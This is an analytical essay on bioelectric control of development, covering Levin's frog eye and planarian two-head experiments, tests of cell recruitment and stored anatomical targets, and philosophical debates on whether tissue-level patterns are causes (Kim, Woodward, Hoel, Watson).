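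The two findings may still be compatible. "Positive" could mean that every piece of eye tissue contained stained cells, but not that every cell was stained. Pai and colleagues were testing whether cells from the normal eyes had migrated to the new sites, which did not require counting individual cells. They had also injected half or all of the early embryo, which left few untreated neighbours to recruit. Recruitment should be easiest to see when only a few cells carry the channel, as Levin says was the case in the picture.

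However, if every cell in the 2012 eyes was stained, those eyes contained no recruited cells, and the picture is the only evidence for the claim. If some were unstained, the label no longer rules out that a few cells came from the normal eye region, at least for extra eyes in the head.

An unstained cell may also have received the treatment. As an injected cell divides, its descendants can inherit different amounts of RNA, and some may have too little of the enzyme to stain visibly but enough of the channel to change their voltage. Even an untreated cell could have joined the eye for ordinary reasons. *A Post-Surgical Retinal Progenitor Cell Niche* describes frog eyes regrowing after surgery, and its preliminary tracing suggests that cells from outside the retinal lineage contribute to a region making up about 15% of the regrown eye. In other species, cells from outside the retina help build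 this region during normal development.

The experiment with lindane, the gap-junction blocker, doesn't settle the question either. It shows that treated cells can form eye tissue when the drug is present, but the researchers counted tadpoles with any ectopic eye tissue and didn't count recruited cells. The dose may also have been too low to block gap junctions fully. Pai and colleagues used 10 micromolar, whereas Blackiston, Anderson and colleagues used 280 micromolar in frog embryos of the same species in *A Novel Method for Inducing Nerve Growth* (2014). Recruitment might not even need gap junctions, since cells can also signal by releasing proteins.

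Other work makes recruitment plausible without showing that voltage causes it. *Pax6- and Six3-Mediated Induction of Lens Cell Fate* describes mouse stem cells in a dish, some of which had received an extra copy of *Pax6* or another eye gene, *Six3*. After 21 days, the cells making lens proteins were often next to treated cells but rarely treated themselves. But in frogs, *Pax6 induces ectopic eyes in a vertebrate* attributes the new lens and retina to Pax6 acting inside the cells that produced the protein. Pax6 may also act between cells, since *Direct non-cell autonomous Pax6 activity regulates eye development in the zebrafish* reports eye defects after researchers injected an antibody against Pax6 into the spaces between cells. Because a change in voltage can switch on *Pax6*, a treated cell might affect its neighbours through this protein without changing their voltage.

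Voltage can affect distant cells. In the 2015 study of brain development, injecting Kv1.5 into the embryo's dorsal cells caused brain defects in about 60% of tadpoles. When the researchers also injected the cells on the belly side, which do not form the brain, the figure fell to about 10%. The distant cells changed how many brain cells died or divided. Recruitment would require more, because the neighbours would have to become a different kind of tissue.

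### The organizer

The classic case of recruitment dates from 1924, when Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold published experiments on newt embryos. They grafted a small piece of tissue from the dorsal side of a pale species' embryo onto the belly side of a darker species' embryo. The host grew a second set of body structures there, in some cases nearly a whole second embryo. The graft mainly formed the notochord, a stiff rod that runs along the back. Most of the new nervous system and much of the surrounding tissue came from the host. Spemann called the grafted region the organizer.

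The two species differed in pigment, which labeled each cell without an injection. Spemann and Mangold could use this to show that host cells had taken on new roles. The picture of the frog lens does not provide that kind of evidence.

The organizer also shows that recruitment doesn't require a shared goal. In the 1930s, embryologists found that even dead organizer tissue could make newt cells form nervous tissue, as could several unrelated chemicals. Much later, biologists discovered that the organizer releases proteins such as noggin and chordin, which block another protein, BMP, that would otherwise make nearby cells become skin. The cells therefore form nervous tissue without needing to measure what the embryo lacks. In many vertebrates, the developing retina similarly helps make the skin above it form a lens, so a patch of treated retina might recruit untreated cells to form a lens in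 the usual way.

A better test would vary the number of treated cells. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lens needs 1,000 cells. If the group is working towards a lens of that size, the number of recruited cells should fall from 900 to 500 as the number of treated cells rises from 100 to 500. If each treated cell simply converts two neighbours on average, the number recruited should instead rise from 200 to 1,000. Researchers would need a permanent label and a check that the recruits did not carry the channel.

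Levin also reports that embryos often have many ectopic eye spots at first but usually end up with one extra eye. He attributes this to a competition in which treated cells signal their neighbours to become eye, while the neighbours signal them to remain gut. The small spots might instead fade because they contain too few cells to sustain *Pax6* activity. If Levin is correct, blocking the neighbours' signals should rescue the small spots, but no one has yet identified those signals.

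### Eyes that see, and tails that regrow

Tadpoles can learn to use an eye on the tail, but the eyes in these experiments were grafts, not products of a voltage change. Blackiston and Levin (2013) grafted eye-forming tissue from one frog embryo onto the tail region of another, and later removed the host's normal eyes. They then trained the tadpoles with mild electric shocks to avoid red light. Among those whose grafted eye had sent nerve fibres towards the spinal cord, about one in five learned to do so. This is remarkable because no evolved pathway connects the tail to the visual parts of the brain. But most of this group failed the test, so the TAME paper's statement that such animals "can see very well" is too strong.

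According to Levin, these eyes also survive metamorphosis. The tail's own cells die as the tadpole becomes a frog, but the eye remains and ends up on the frog's rear. An eye can therefore form and persist among tissues that don't normally surround it. Embryonic cells from medaka, a small fish, can even form a lens and retina in a dish.

Voltage affects how nerves grow from grafted eyes. Blackiston and colleagues found that eyes grafted onto the tail usually sent out few fibres or none. When they depolarised the embryo with ivermectin, 37% of 59 animals had fibres spread through much of the tail fin and trunk. Treating only the donor tissue before the graft had no significant effect, so the result depended on the voltage of the surrounding host tissue. Science News' *Tadpole eye transplant shows new way to grow nerves* includes a photograph of the reverse effect, in which fibres stop at a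 barrier of highly charged host cells.

The eye's location also mattered. When Blackiston and colleagues put a donor eye where the normal eye had been, it grew a single optic nerve to the usual part of the brain, even in the presence of ivermectin. Presumably the normal guidance signals in the head were enough to direct the fibres there.

A brief change in ion flow can restart the growth of a tadpole's tail. Tseng and colleagues (2010) gave tadpoles a drug that carries sodium into cells, during the short period when they cannot normally regrow a tail. One hour of treatment started regrowth, including new spinal cord and muscle, which continued for days without the drug. Levin adds that when the whole animal is bathed in monensin, a drug of this kind, a tail wound grows a tail and a leg wound grows a leg. The information that specifies the organ must therefore come from the tissue at the wound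 rather than from the drug.

### Subroutine, goal or option space?

The eye and tail experiments look much like calls to a subroutine. Neither a single voltage value nor an hour of sodium influx can specify the structure of an eye or a spinal cord, so cells must already have most of what they need to build these organs. Levin writes of organ-building cascades tied to "specific voltage state triggers".

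A signal to build an eye works only in cells that can respond to it. *Identification of Retinal Transformation Hot Spots in Developing Drosophila Epithelia* reports a test of this in fruit flies. Researchers switched on eye-building genes in many different groups of cells, using 5,037 genetic combinations. Only 89 of these, fewer than 2%, produced adult flies with extra eyes. Some combinations killed the flies early, so the figure may understate how many cells could respond, but most cells evidently did not form an eye. In the frog experiments, too, only a small share of the injected cells became eye tissue.

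The same signal can call a subroutine and set a goal. Pressing the "return home" button on a drone starts a stored procedure, but the drone then corrects for wind on the way. The voltage change might likewise start a process that works towards a complete eye. The many isolated patches of lens and pigment count somewhat against this, since a group of cells aiming at a whole eye should have tried to supply the missing parts. The cells may have tried but lacked suitable neighbours. The evidence for that would be recruitment of neighbouring cells, which remains in doubt.

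Surgery could help to show whether the voltage change starts a process with a goal or a fixed procedure. Frog embryos can regrow a normal eye after surgeons have removed much of it, so an experimenter could remove part of an eye growing on the gut and see whether it replaces the missing part and stops at the right size. A process with a goal would do this, whereas a fixed procedure would leave the eye damaged.

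Voltage may also deform the cells' option space. In the landscape model, the added channel would tilt the ground until a future gut cell rolled into the hollow for eye cells, and feedback between voltage and *Pax6* could then keep it there. If this is right, removing the channel early should let the cell roll back, while removing it later should make no difference. Injected RNA is poorly suited to this test because the channel protein can persist for an unknown time after the RNA is gone. A channel that researchers can open and close with light would be better.

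The nerve experiment is the clearer case of deformation. The host's voltage affected which areas the fibres could easily grow into, while each fibre still found its own way, often pulling back and growing in another direction. But the experimenters set the voltage, as they set the drug concentrations in the spinal cord study. One could test whether embryos steer their own cells this way by removing the future eye cells from one side of an embryo just before the negative patches appear. If the embryo uses voltage to correct its anatomy, a new patch should form among the remaining cells, and those cells should build the missing eye.

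## How cells come to share a target, and how it can be rewritten

In the frog experiments, researchers set the voltage and the cells responded. A tissue that steers its own cells needs its own target and a way to store it. Levin's account of how single cells come to share a target starts with the gap junctions between them.

### From many small loops to a larger one

A signal that arrives through a gap junction, unlike a hormone, carries no mark of having come from outside the cell. Suppose an injury raises the calcium level in one cell, and the raised level persists for a while as a chemical trace of the injury. If the change spreads through a junction, the uninjured neighbour acquires the same trace, and nothing chemical distinguishes it from one of the neighbour's own. Levin argues that such sharing blurs the boundary between the two cells, so that both respond to what has happened to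 either.

How wide an area joined cells can measure depends on how well the junctions conduct. Imagine a row of cells in which current passes between neighbours with conductance *g_j* and leaks out through each cell's own membrane with conductance *g_m*. If one cell's voltage changes, the effect fades with the number of cells *n* along the row as e^(−n/λ), where

λ = √(g_j/g_m).

When the junctions conduct a hundred times better than the membrane, λ is ten cells. If a drug reduces the junctions' conductance a hundredfold, λ falls to about one cell, and each cell is again nearly isolated from its neighbours. Levin suggests that cells become isolated in this way in some tumours.

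Measuring a wider area does not by itself give a group a new kind of goal. Ten thermostats wired together could keep the average temperature of ten rooms at 20 degrees, even with one room at 15. No single thermostat had that goal, but it is still about temperature. For cell voltages to set a goal such as the number of heads on a worm, the cells have to hold a pattern of voltages across the tissue and build different structures according to that pattern.

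### How joined cells can hold a pattern

A single cell can hold either of two voltages if it has the right channels. *Bioelectric memory* describes simulations of amphibian egg cells with extra Kir2.1, a potassium channel that conducts well when the cell is very negative and shuts as the cell depolarises. Open potassium channels keep the cell negative, which keeps the channels open. If something depolarises the cell far enough, the channels shut, and a steady leak of other ions holds the cell at a higher voltage. Simulated cells that started anywhere in the normal range settled at one of two voltages. The switch also requires low levels of many other potassium channels, so it would not work in every tissue.

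The landscape with hollows at −1 and +1 can represent such a cell. Give two cells the states *x₁* and *x₂*, and let a junction of strength *g* pull each towards the other:

dx₁/dt = x₁ − x₁³ + g(x₂ − x₁),

with the same equation for *x₂* once the labels change places. The cells can always rest with both at −1 or both at +1. They can also rest on opposite sides, at *a* and −*a*, where setting the rate of change to zero gives a² = 1 − 2g. This mixed pattern is stable only if a² is greater than 1/3, so *g* has to be below 1/3. Weakly joined cells can therefore hold a pattern that varies from place to place, while strongly joined cells end up alike.

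A temporary break in the junction can change the pattern permanently. With *g* = 0.2 and both cells starting at +1, a steady leftward push of strength 0.43 on one cell moves it only to about 0.67, because its neighbour holds it back, and it returns when the push ends. If a drug blocks the junction, the same push carries the cell over the ridge, because a lone cell can withstand a push of only 0.385. The cell stays on the left after the push stops and the junction reopens. The pair has moved from one stable pattern to another without any change to the cells' parts.

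### Worms with two heads

In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) cut the heads and tails off *Dugesia japonica*, the planarian from the barium experiments. They kept the trunks for three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, and then moved them to spring water. Three weeks after the cut, 25% of nearly 600 trunks had grown into worms with a head at each end. About 72% looked normal, and the rest had no eyes.

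Octanol washes out of the tissues within a day. Durant and colleagues cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, in some cases eight weeks after the first operation, and almost a quarter grew two heads. The drug had therefore affected at least some of these worms, although most biologists would have assumed from their appearance that it had not.

| Worms before the cut | Treatment after the cut | Result |
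|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | 25% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Plain water | All 100 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, after octanol | Plain water | 23% of 155 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, after octanol | Octanol again | 24.5% of 439 grew two heads |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 34% of 102 grew one head |
| Normal-looking, after octanol | SCH-28080 | 1% of 100 grew two heads |

The normal-looking worms kept producing two-headed ones in about the same proportion through repeated rounds of cutting. Whether a piece becomes two-headed or normal-looking seems to be a matter of chance. A hidden defect in a fixed quarter of the worms can't explain the result, because the first recut would have exposed all of those and later rounds would have produced none. Even neighbouring slices of one trunk sometimes grew into different kinds of worm after the same treatment.

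SCH-28080 blocks a pump that exchanges hydrogen ions for potassium, and it makes the voltage of planarian cells more negative. The worms that returned to one head under this drug kept one head through at least four more rounds of cutting. A mutation is unlikely to explain these changes in head number. The worms were clones, and a brief treatment probably wouldn't cause the same mutation in so many of them. A drug that alters voltage probably wouldn't reverse such a mutation either.

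### What differs in a normal-looking worm?

A one-headed worm that can grow two heads after a cut in plain water must already differ in some way from an untreated worm. Durant and colleagues found a difference using a voltage-sensitive dye. In an untreated worm, the head end is depolarised relative to the tail, but the treated worms also had a depolarised region near the tail. Markers of brain tissue and early head formation still appeared only at the front, a gene typical of tails was as active as usual at the back, and dividing stem cells had their normal distribution.

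This is the strongest evidence so far for a stored target, because the supposed setpoint has changed while the anatomy has not. Similarly, a thermostat can be set to a new temperature before the room warms up.

The voltage measurements have two limitations. The dye reveals only about the outer 50 micrometres of the worm, and the comparison used only treated worms that later grew two heads. It therefore cannot show whether the treated worms that grew one head had normal tails, or had the same depolarised tails and grew one head by chance.

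The voltage pattern could matter without being a plan for two heads. Durant and colleagues suggest that a signal normally travels from head to tail and makes the rear wound grow a tail. A depolarised tail interrupts the signal, so the processes that build heads and tails compete at the wound, and the result is partly random. On this explanation, the treated worm has lost some of its guidance. In *Darwin's agential materials*, Levin makes the stronger claim that the treatment sets the circuit to specify "two heads". That description fits the worms that already have two heads, but a circuit set to two heads should not produce one head three times out of four.

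The proposed competition also doesn't explain why the front wound nearly always grows a head. Durant and colleagues suppose that the competition happens at both wounds after a recut, which ought to give some worms a tail at the front, but only 2 or 3% of the worms grew without eyes.

### Nerves and chemical gradients

Lasting chemical gradients are the obvious alternative to voltage. A protein called β-catenin is most abundant towards a planarian's tail and promotes tail growth, and cut pieces grow two heads when researchers reduce its production. But the gradients must re-form after each cut, which takes up to three days, so something must determine which way they point. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (Pietak, Bischof and colleagues, 2019), a study from Levin's own laboratory, proposed that nerves set this direction by carrying signalling molecules along their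 fibres.

To test the idea, they cut small strips from the edge of the worm, where the fibres run sideways. In all 94 of these strips, the new head-to-tail axis formed at right angles to the old one, whereas all 103 strips that included a main nerve cord kept the old direction. A chemical gradient left over from the intact worm would have preserved the old direction in both groups, as would a leftover voltage gradient, unless the cut had somehow rotated it.

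In a two-headed worm, the nerves seem to point in opposite directions on either side of the midpoint. Pietak and colleagues removed both heads from such worms and compared the remaining pieces. Two heads grew back on 89 of the 90 pieces that contained the midpoint, but on only 3 of the 41 pieces without it.

This result changes how to interpret the 100 two-headed worms in the table. Durant and colleagues had cut them so that each piece contained the midpoint. Pieces from almost anywhere in a normal planarian grow back into one-headed worms. If the target had changed from one head to two throughout the body, most pieces of a two-headed worm should grow two heads.

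The nerve explanation is weaker for the normal-looking worms, because nobody has shown that their nerves are unusual. The brain marker showed nerve tissue in the usual places in five of them, but it cannot show which way molecules travel along the fibres. The tiny hairs on a planarian's underside beat away from each head, so filming them in normal-looking worms before cutting may help to decide between the nerve and voltage explanations. Durant and colleagues also leave open the possibility of lasting chemical changes to how cells package their DNA.

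The drug that restores one head, SCH-28080, might have suppressed the rear head directly. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* notes that it can produce worms with no head at all. Suppressing the rear head could have left the worms with nerves that pointed one way and kept them one-headed after later cuts. This could explain the rescue of the two-headed worms. It explains the rescue of the normal-looking ones less well, since suppressing a head for one round should not remove whatever was already different about them. According to Durant and colleagues, the drug did remove that difference, and later cuts produced only one-headed worms.

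### Evidence from other laboratories

Several other laboratories have found that ions affect the choice between head and tail. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* credits Marsh and Beams with controlling the direction of a planarian's axis by electrical signals in the 1940s and 1950s. Nogi, Zhang and colleagues (2009) gave *Dugesia* trunks praziquantel, a drug for parasitic worms, in *A Novel Biological Activity of Praziquantel Requiring Voltage-Operated Ca2+ Channel β Subunits*. About 87% grew two heads, while none of more than 1,000 untreated trunks did. When the researchers reduced production of one part of a voltage-sensitive calcium channel, the share that grew two heads fell to about 10%. This is good independent evidence that ion channels influence which structure grows, but it doesn't show that the influence lasts through later cuts.

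Tratkiewicz and Gąsiorowski (2025), in *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity*, studied another flatworm, *Stenostomum brevipharyngium*, and found some worms that had grown a head in place of a tail without any treatment. They cut six of these worms through the middle of the two-headed section, and no piece grew a second head. *Dugesia* pieces without the midpoint usually grow one head too, so this result may not reflect a difference between the species.

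Evidence also comes from laboratories that study zebrafish fin growth without relying on Levin's framework. A cut fin normally regrows to its former length. In 2005 Iovine and colleagues reported that mutations in connexin43, a gap-junction protein, make fins short. In 2014 Perathoner and colleagues traced the overgrown fins of a mutant called *another longfin* to an overactive potassium channel, which makes cells more negative inside. Both gap junctions and voltage therefore affect the size of a whole organ.

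These fish carry permanent mutations, however, so they do not show that anyone can change a fin's size without changing its genes. The mutations may not change a setpoint, either. In 2021, Stewart and colleagues found that a third mutant, *longfin*, makes another potassium channel in the wrong cells, which prolongs the fin's growth. A fin could grow larger this way without having a higher setpoint.

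Deer antlers would be a better example of a rewritten pattern. Deer shed their antlers and grow new ones each year. According to Levin, a wound to an antler can lead to an extra branch at the same place in later years. For months, cells in the scalp would have to keep a record of a position on a structure that no longer exists. However, Levin does not give the number of deer or how often the branch returned. The record might also be in the nerves, which grow into each new antler from tissue that the deer keeps.

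### A target or just two stable states?

Magnets can reproduce some of what the two-headed worms do, and we can predict their behaviour without saying they have a target. If two bar magnets are joined end to end with both north poles facing outwards, any piece that includes the join has a north pole at each end, while a piece from either side has one north pole and one south. A strong enough outside field can also remagnetise the bar.

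But a system with two stable states can also have a stored target. A thermostat dial with two notches has two stable positions, and each one sets a target temperature. The worms would have a target in the same sense if something in them compared their current anatomy with the stored state and corrected the difference.

The normal-looking worms are a problem for Levin's interpretation. A one-headed worm with a setpoint of two heads should start growing another straight away, but some of these worms had kept one head for eight weeks when the researchers cut them again. Durant and colleagues avoid the contradiction by describing the target as the form the animal will build after a future injury. That makes it more like a setting for a subroutine that injury triggers than a value the body keeps correcting towards.

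"Memory" also suggests that the stored state should depend on the details of a past event. The worms are a weak case of this because many different events lead to two heads, including exposure to octanol or praziquantel and a shortage of β-catenin. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* mentions four two-headed worms from a single untreated culture. *Planarian regeneration in space* reports one two-headed worm among 15 that regrew on the International Space Station without any drug, and it grew two heads again after being cut in plain water. The second head can evidently persist whatever caused it, but we can infer little about the cause from it.

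Head shape varies more widely. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that another planarian, *Girardia dorotocephala*, grew heads resembling those of three other species after a brief treatment with octanol. Chance determined which shape appeared, so the experimenters could not choose the shape. The treatment seems to have moved the tissue among a few available states. An antler would be different if its extra branch really marks the site of the wound. A record that could specify any of 30 positions would hold about five bits, compared with one bit for the choice between one head and two.

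In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, Levin judges words like "memory" by whether they lead to new experiments and discoveries. "Memory" has already been useful by this standard, since Durant and colleagues went back to worms that other researchers would have counted as unaffected. Someone who thought only about stable states could have done the same, though apparently nobody had.

A prediction about a new anatomy would be more convincing. An experimenter might briefly depolarise a patch on the side of an untreated worm, confirm that the patch stayed depolarised afterwards, and then cut the worm there. If voltage stores the positions of heads, a head should grow from the cut. If the direction of the nerves determines where heads grow, one should grow there only if the fibres point towards the cut.

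## Whether the higher level is a cause in its own right

The depolarised patch near a treated flatworm's tail consists of cells with certain voltages, joined in certain ways. If those cells' states are enough to cause whatever happens next, it is hard to see what the patch itself could add. The same problem arises for any goal that a tissue stores in such a pattern. Philosophers have argued about this problem for decades, mostly when discussing minds and brains.

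### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known version of the problem. Gozzano (2008), in *Levels, orders and the causal status of mental properties*, sets out its four premises. Kim wrote them for mental and physical properties, but they are easy to restate for a tissue. Let T be the tissue's voltage pattern and C the detailed state of all its cells, including their contents, connections and immediate surroundings.

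1. Supervenience: C fixes T, so the pattern cannot change unless something about the cells changes.
2. Closure: if a change in the cells has a cause at some moment, then C at that moment includes a sufficient cause of it.
3. Irreducibility: T is not identical to C.
4. Exclusion: no event has two sufficient causes, except in special cases such as two bullets hitting a victim at the same instant.

Suppose that T causes a second head. The head consists of cells in some new state, C*, so T could produce the head only by producing C*. By closure, C was already a sufficient cause of C*. Since T and C are different, C* now has two sufficient causes, and the case is unlike that of the two bullets. One of the causes must therefore be rejected, and closure rules out rejecting C. The tissue's target would then change with the cells without causing anything, as a car's shadow follows the car without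 steering it.

### How far down the argument goes

Kim meant to preserve causation in biology. According to *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block, 2003), he accepted that an arrangement of parts can have causal powers that none of the parts has. For example, a voltage difference between two cells drives a current through the gap junction joining them, though neither cell has a voltage difference by itself. On Kim's view, the difference does not compete with the two cells' voltages because it is those voltages in that arrangement. In effect, he accepts that the higher level is reducible in cases like this.

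That protects a pattern described in full detail, but not a coarser one. Many combinations of cell voltages would count as "a depolarised tail", so the coarser pattern isn't identical to any one of them. Kim usually answered that one name then covers several different properties. Block replies that diamond and glass are rigid for different molecular reasons, yet both obey the same laws of motion as long as they stay rigid. Splitting rigidity into two properties would hide what they have in common.

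Block also objects that the exclusion premise applies at every level. If cells displace tissues as causes, then molecules displace cells, and atoms displace molecules. Physicists don't know whether there is a lowest level. If there isn't, the premise implies that nothing at any level causes anything. Accepting it would therefore leave us unsure whether cancer has ever killed anyone. So a biologist can't use the argument to show that cells are causes but tissues aren't.

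The exclusion premise looks doubtful in everyday cases too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, Gus steps on someone's toe. Gus and his foot both cause the pain, and we don't think either cause rules out the other. Kim could reply that this doesn't answer his real question of how a higher-level property can be a cause at all.

Rejecting the premise also doesn't make every feature of a whole a cause. When a singer shatters a glass, it breaks because of the note's pitch, whatever the sung word means. A defender of tissue-level causes needs some way to tell which features of a tissue are causes and which are not.

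### Changing the tissue-level variable

James Woodward's interventionist theory provides a test for causation. Roughly, one variable causes another if intervening on the first would change the second while other causes stay fixed. When a singer breaks a glass, a different word at the same pitch would still have broken it, but the same word sung much lower would not, so the pitch is a cause of the break and the word is not. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) argues that a higher-level property can pass this test even if it is not identical to the lower-level state that realises it.

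Woodward's definition of causation requires holding other causes fixed, but nobody can change a tissue's voltage pattern while holding every cell's voltage fixed. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, develop this difficulty into an argument that needs neither closure nor the exclusion premise. A proper intervention on the pattern must not affect the outcome by any route that bypasses the pattern. But whatever changes the pattern also changes the cells, and the cells affect the outcome too. So no proper intervention on the pattern exists, and by Woodward's definition the pattern causes nothing.

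Gebharter and Sekatskaya avoid this conclusion by supposing that the lower level makes the higher level probable without determining it. That may work for minds, but not for a tissue's average voltage, which follows from the cells' voltages by arithmetic.

Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, instead rejects the requirement. An intervention on a higher-level variable also changes its lower-level realiser, but the realiser is not a confounder (a separate factor that could explain the result). This seems right. If octanol harmed a worm's nerves as well as altering its voltage pattern, the nerve damage would be a confounder, but the voltages that make up the pattern are not separate from it. Without this amendment, we could not say that warming the air switches off a thermostat, because warming the air also changes the motion of its molecules.

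The interventionist reply is strongest when the remaining cell-level details make no difference. This is sometimes true and sometimes false, as the landscape model shows. Suppose each cell has a single hollow at *h* and moves towards it according to dx/dt = h − x. Averaging over all the cells gives

dx̄/dt = h − x̄,

where x̄ is the average state. Its future depends only on *h* and its present value. Two cells at 0.4 and 0.6 have the same average as two cells at 0 and 1, and the averages of the two pairs remain equal from then on.

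Cells with two hollows behave differently. With *h* held at 0.2, one pair of cells starts at 0 and 0 and another at −1 and +1, so both pairs start with an average of zero. The first pair ends with an average of about 1.09, because both cells roll to the right. The second ends at about 0.10, because one cell stays in the left hollow. Setting the average to zero therefore has no single effect, which makes the average a poor candidate for a cause.

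Experiments can partly settle whether a tissue-level variable is a cause. In the frog experiments, channels for different ions had similar effects on eye formation. The corresponding test in flatworms would be to create the same depolarised region with several different channels. If the share of two-headed worms stayed the same, the voltage pattern would count as a cause by this test. If the share depended on the channel used, the pattern would be a proxy for some other cause.

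### Slow patterns and fast cells

Another defence of the higher level appeals to differences in speed. A tissue's collective variables may change slowly while the states of single cells change quickly. Suppose a cell settles into a hollow in one minute, and the signal *h* that shapes its landscape takes 100 minutes to change appreciably. The cell settles much as it would if *h* were fixed, but over several hours the cells together may shift *h*. The tissue and its cells can therefore influence each other without the tissue having to act on the states that compose it at that same moment.

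Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, describes a simulated network in which the connections between parts change more slowly than the parts' states. The parts quickly settle into a state that satisfies some of the constraints between them. Occasional shocks scramble their states without changing the connections, and the parts settle again. Between shocks, the connections adjust slightly to reinforce whichever states occur together. A good solution tends to be reachable from more starting states than a poor one, so the network visits it more often and the adjustments favour it further. After many rounds, the network finds good solutions more reliably, sometimes including ones it has never visited. It does this without a teacher or any signal that rewards the network as a whole.

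This explains how an organisation that helps the whole can arise from local changes and then guide the parts. It does not refute Kim's argument, because the connections at any moment are part of the detailed state C. Yesterday's tissue pattern may have shaped today's cells, but closure implies that yesterday's cells shaped them too.

Watson grants that a complete mechanistic account may exist, but he separates the question of how a system works from the question of why it works that way and not another. His example is a tiny neural network that must answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each of the two units in the middle of the network could compute any of eight functions, provided the other computed a suitable one, so we can't tell from the network's correct answers which function either one computes. To explain why one unit came to compute its function, we have to refer to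 the other unit, whose function developed in response to the first.

Watson concludes that the explanation has to involve the history of the whole system. A critic can agree and still point out that this history consists of the parts interacting. The example shows that we cannot explain the parts one at a time, but we may still be able to explain them all together.

Slowness is not evidence of a goal either. A valley directs the stream that runs through it, and the stream reshapes the valley over thousands of years, but neither has a goal.

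### Can a coarse description carry more causal information?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to show mathematically that the higher level can be the stronger cause. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), he called causal emergence a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real". The theory relies on effective information, a measure of how much a system's starting state reveals about its next state when the system is set to each of its possible states equally often.

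Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example with eight states. We can picture seven of them as different detailed states of tissue that will build a tail, and the eighth as a state of tissue that will build a head. A tail state changes at random into any of the seven tail states, itself included. The head state stays as it is.

If all eight starting states are equally likely, so are all eight next states, and the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Knowing the starting state removes all of this uncertainty for the head, but leaves log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, for a tail. The effective information is therefore

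3 − (7/8) × 2.81 ≈ 0.54 bits.

If we describe the tissue only as "tail" or "head" and set it to each equally often, the next state has one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. The coarse description therefore has one bit of effective information, nearly twice as much as the detailed one.

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the gain comes from changing the odds between the two calculations. The detailed calculation starts the system in one of the seven lumped states seven times out of eight, while the coarse calculation does so only half the time. Both descriptions carry 0.54 bits if we use the seven-in-eight odds for both, and one bit if we use even odds. With matching odds, the coarse description can never carry more information than the detailed one, because anyone who knows the detailed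 state can work out the coarse one.

*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique from the California Institute of Technology, likewise objects that the even odds do not come from the system. It adds that Hoel's coarse interventions are ambiguous, because setting the tissue to "tail" means averaging over seven detailed interventions. The averaging does no harm here, since all seven have the same effect, but it can matter in other cases, as the pairs of cells at 0 and 0 and at −1 and +1 show.

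*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) defends giving the higher-level states even odds, arguing that nobody tests a light switch by weighting its positions by the number of atoms involved. People do generally experiment this way, but an experimenter who sets the tissue to "head" half the time also puts it in one of the detailed "head" states half the time, so the detailed description carries the full bit too.

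The newer theory no longer depends on this choice. It scores a description by how reliably causes produce their effects and how specific each effect is to its cause. In the theory's information-based form, the score is the information that the starting state carries divided by the most that a description with that number of states could carry. With matching odds of seven in eight, the detailed description scores 0.54/3, or 0.18, and the coarse one scores 0.54/1, or 0.54. The coarse description scores higher with the same amount of information because it makes fewer distinctions that don't matter. Hoel now holds that higher levels add to the lowest level's causal contribution without overriding it.

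Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, found such gains with more than a dozen measures from several fields. They also prove that the measures share a few basic ingredients, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the number of measures suggests.

The theory is more persuasive as advice on choosing what to control. *Causal Geometry* (2020) compares a dimmer with a light switch. A precise dimmer offers more control, but if its settings are very inaccurate, the intermediate positions are useless and using only the two extremes works better. Similarly, a biologist who cannot set each cell's voltage precisely may do better by changing a pattern across the tissue.

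However, effective information does not measure goals. Hoel notes that if every state leads to the same next state, no state makes any difference to the future. A body that always recovered its normal anatomy would be close to this, so its present anatomy would carry almost no information about its final one. Similarly, in a room with a good thermostat, the temperature in two hours is much easier to predict from the position of the dial than from the temperature now. The setpoint therefore has to be included among the variables to find the cause.

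### More agency than the parts

Watson defines agency by comparing the same parts under two organisations. A system has gained agency if its present organisation lets the parts do what they already tend to do, but better than they could before. Applying this definition doesn't require settling whether the whole has causal powers beyond those of its parts. The definition is relative to scale, because it measures the agency of a whole against that of its parts and sets no absolute threshold.

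A made-up example shows what "better" means. Four cells, A, B, C and D, can each be in a left or a right state. Three pairs match if they can: A and B for two points, C and D for two, and B and C for one. Suppose A and B are on the left while C and D are on the right. The score is four out of five, but the cells are stuck, because if B moves alone it loses two points and gains one. If the cells are organised so that A follows B, the score drops temporarily to three when B moves to the right, then rises to five when A joins it and all three pairs match.

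This is much like Romeo going round the wall, except that the obstacle is conflict between the parts. Watson admits that the lowest degrees of agency on this account are barely agency, since even a ball with momentum can sometimes roll over a small bump into a deeper hollow.

For an embryo, the answer depends on what goal we attribute to its cells. Watson suggests that the goal is survival and reproduction. By that standard, an adult body does far better than its cells would on their own, since single-celled organisms do not normally form colonies of tens of trillions that live on dry land for decades. The embryo does less well in places, such as between the developing fingers, where cells die. If each cell's goal is instead to reach its own setpoint, Levin's stress sharing is a good example of the whole doing better, because neighbouring cells accept more stress for a while and the tissue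 as a whole ends up with less. A fair test would compare the intact embryo with the same cells separated, mixed up and given the same nutrients.

Grains of sand have no goals, but we can stipulate that each one "tends" to move downhill. In a heap, the grains hold one another up on the slope. The heap's arrangement keeps most of them higher than they would be if they could all roll freely, so the heap has no more agency than its grains.

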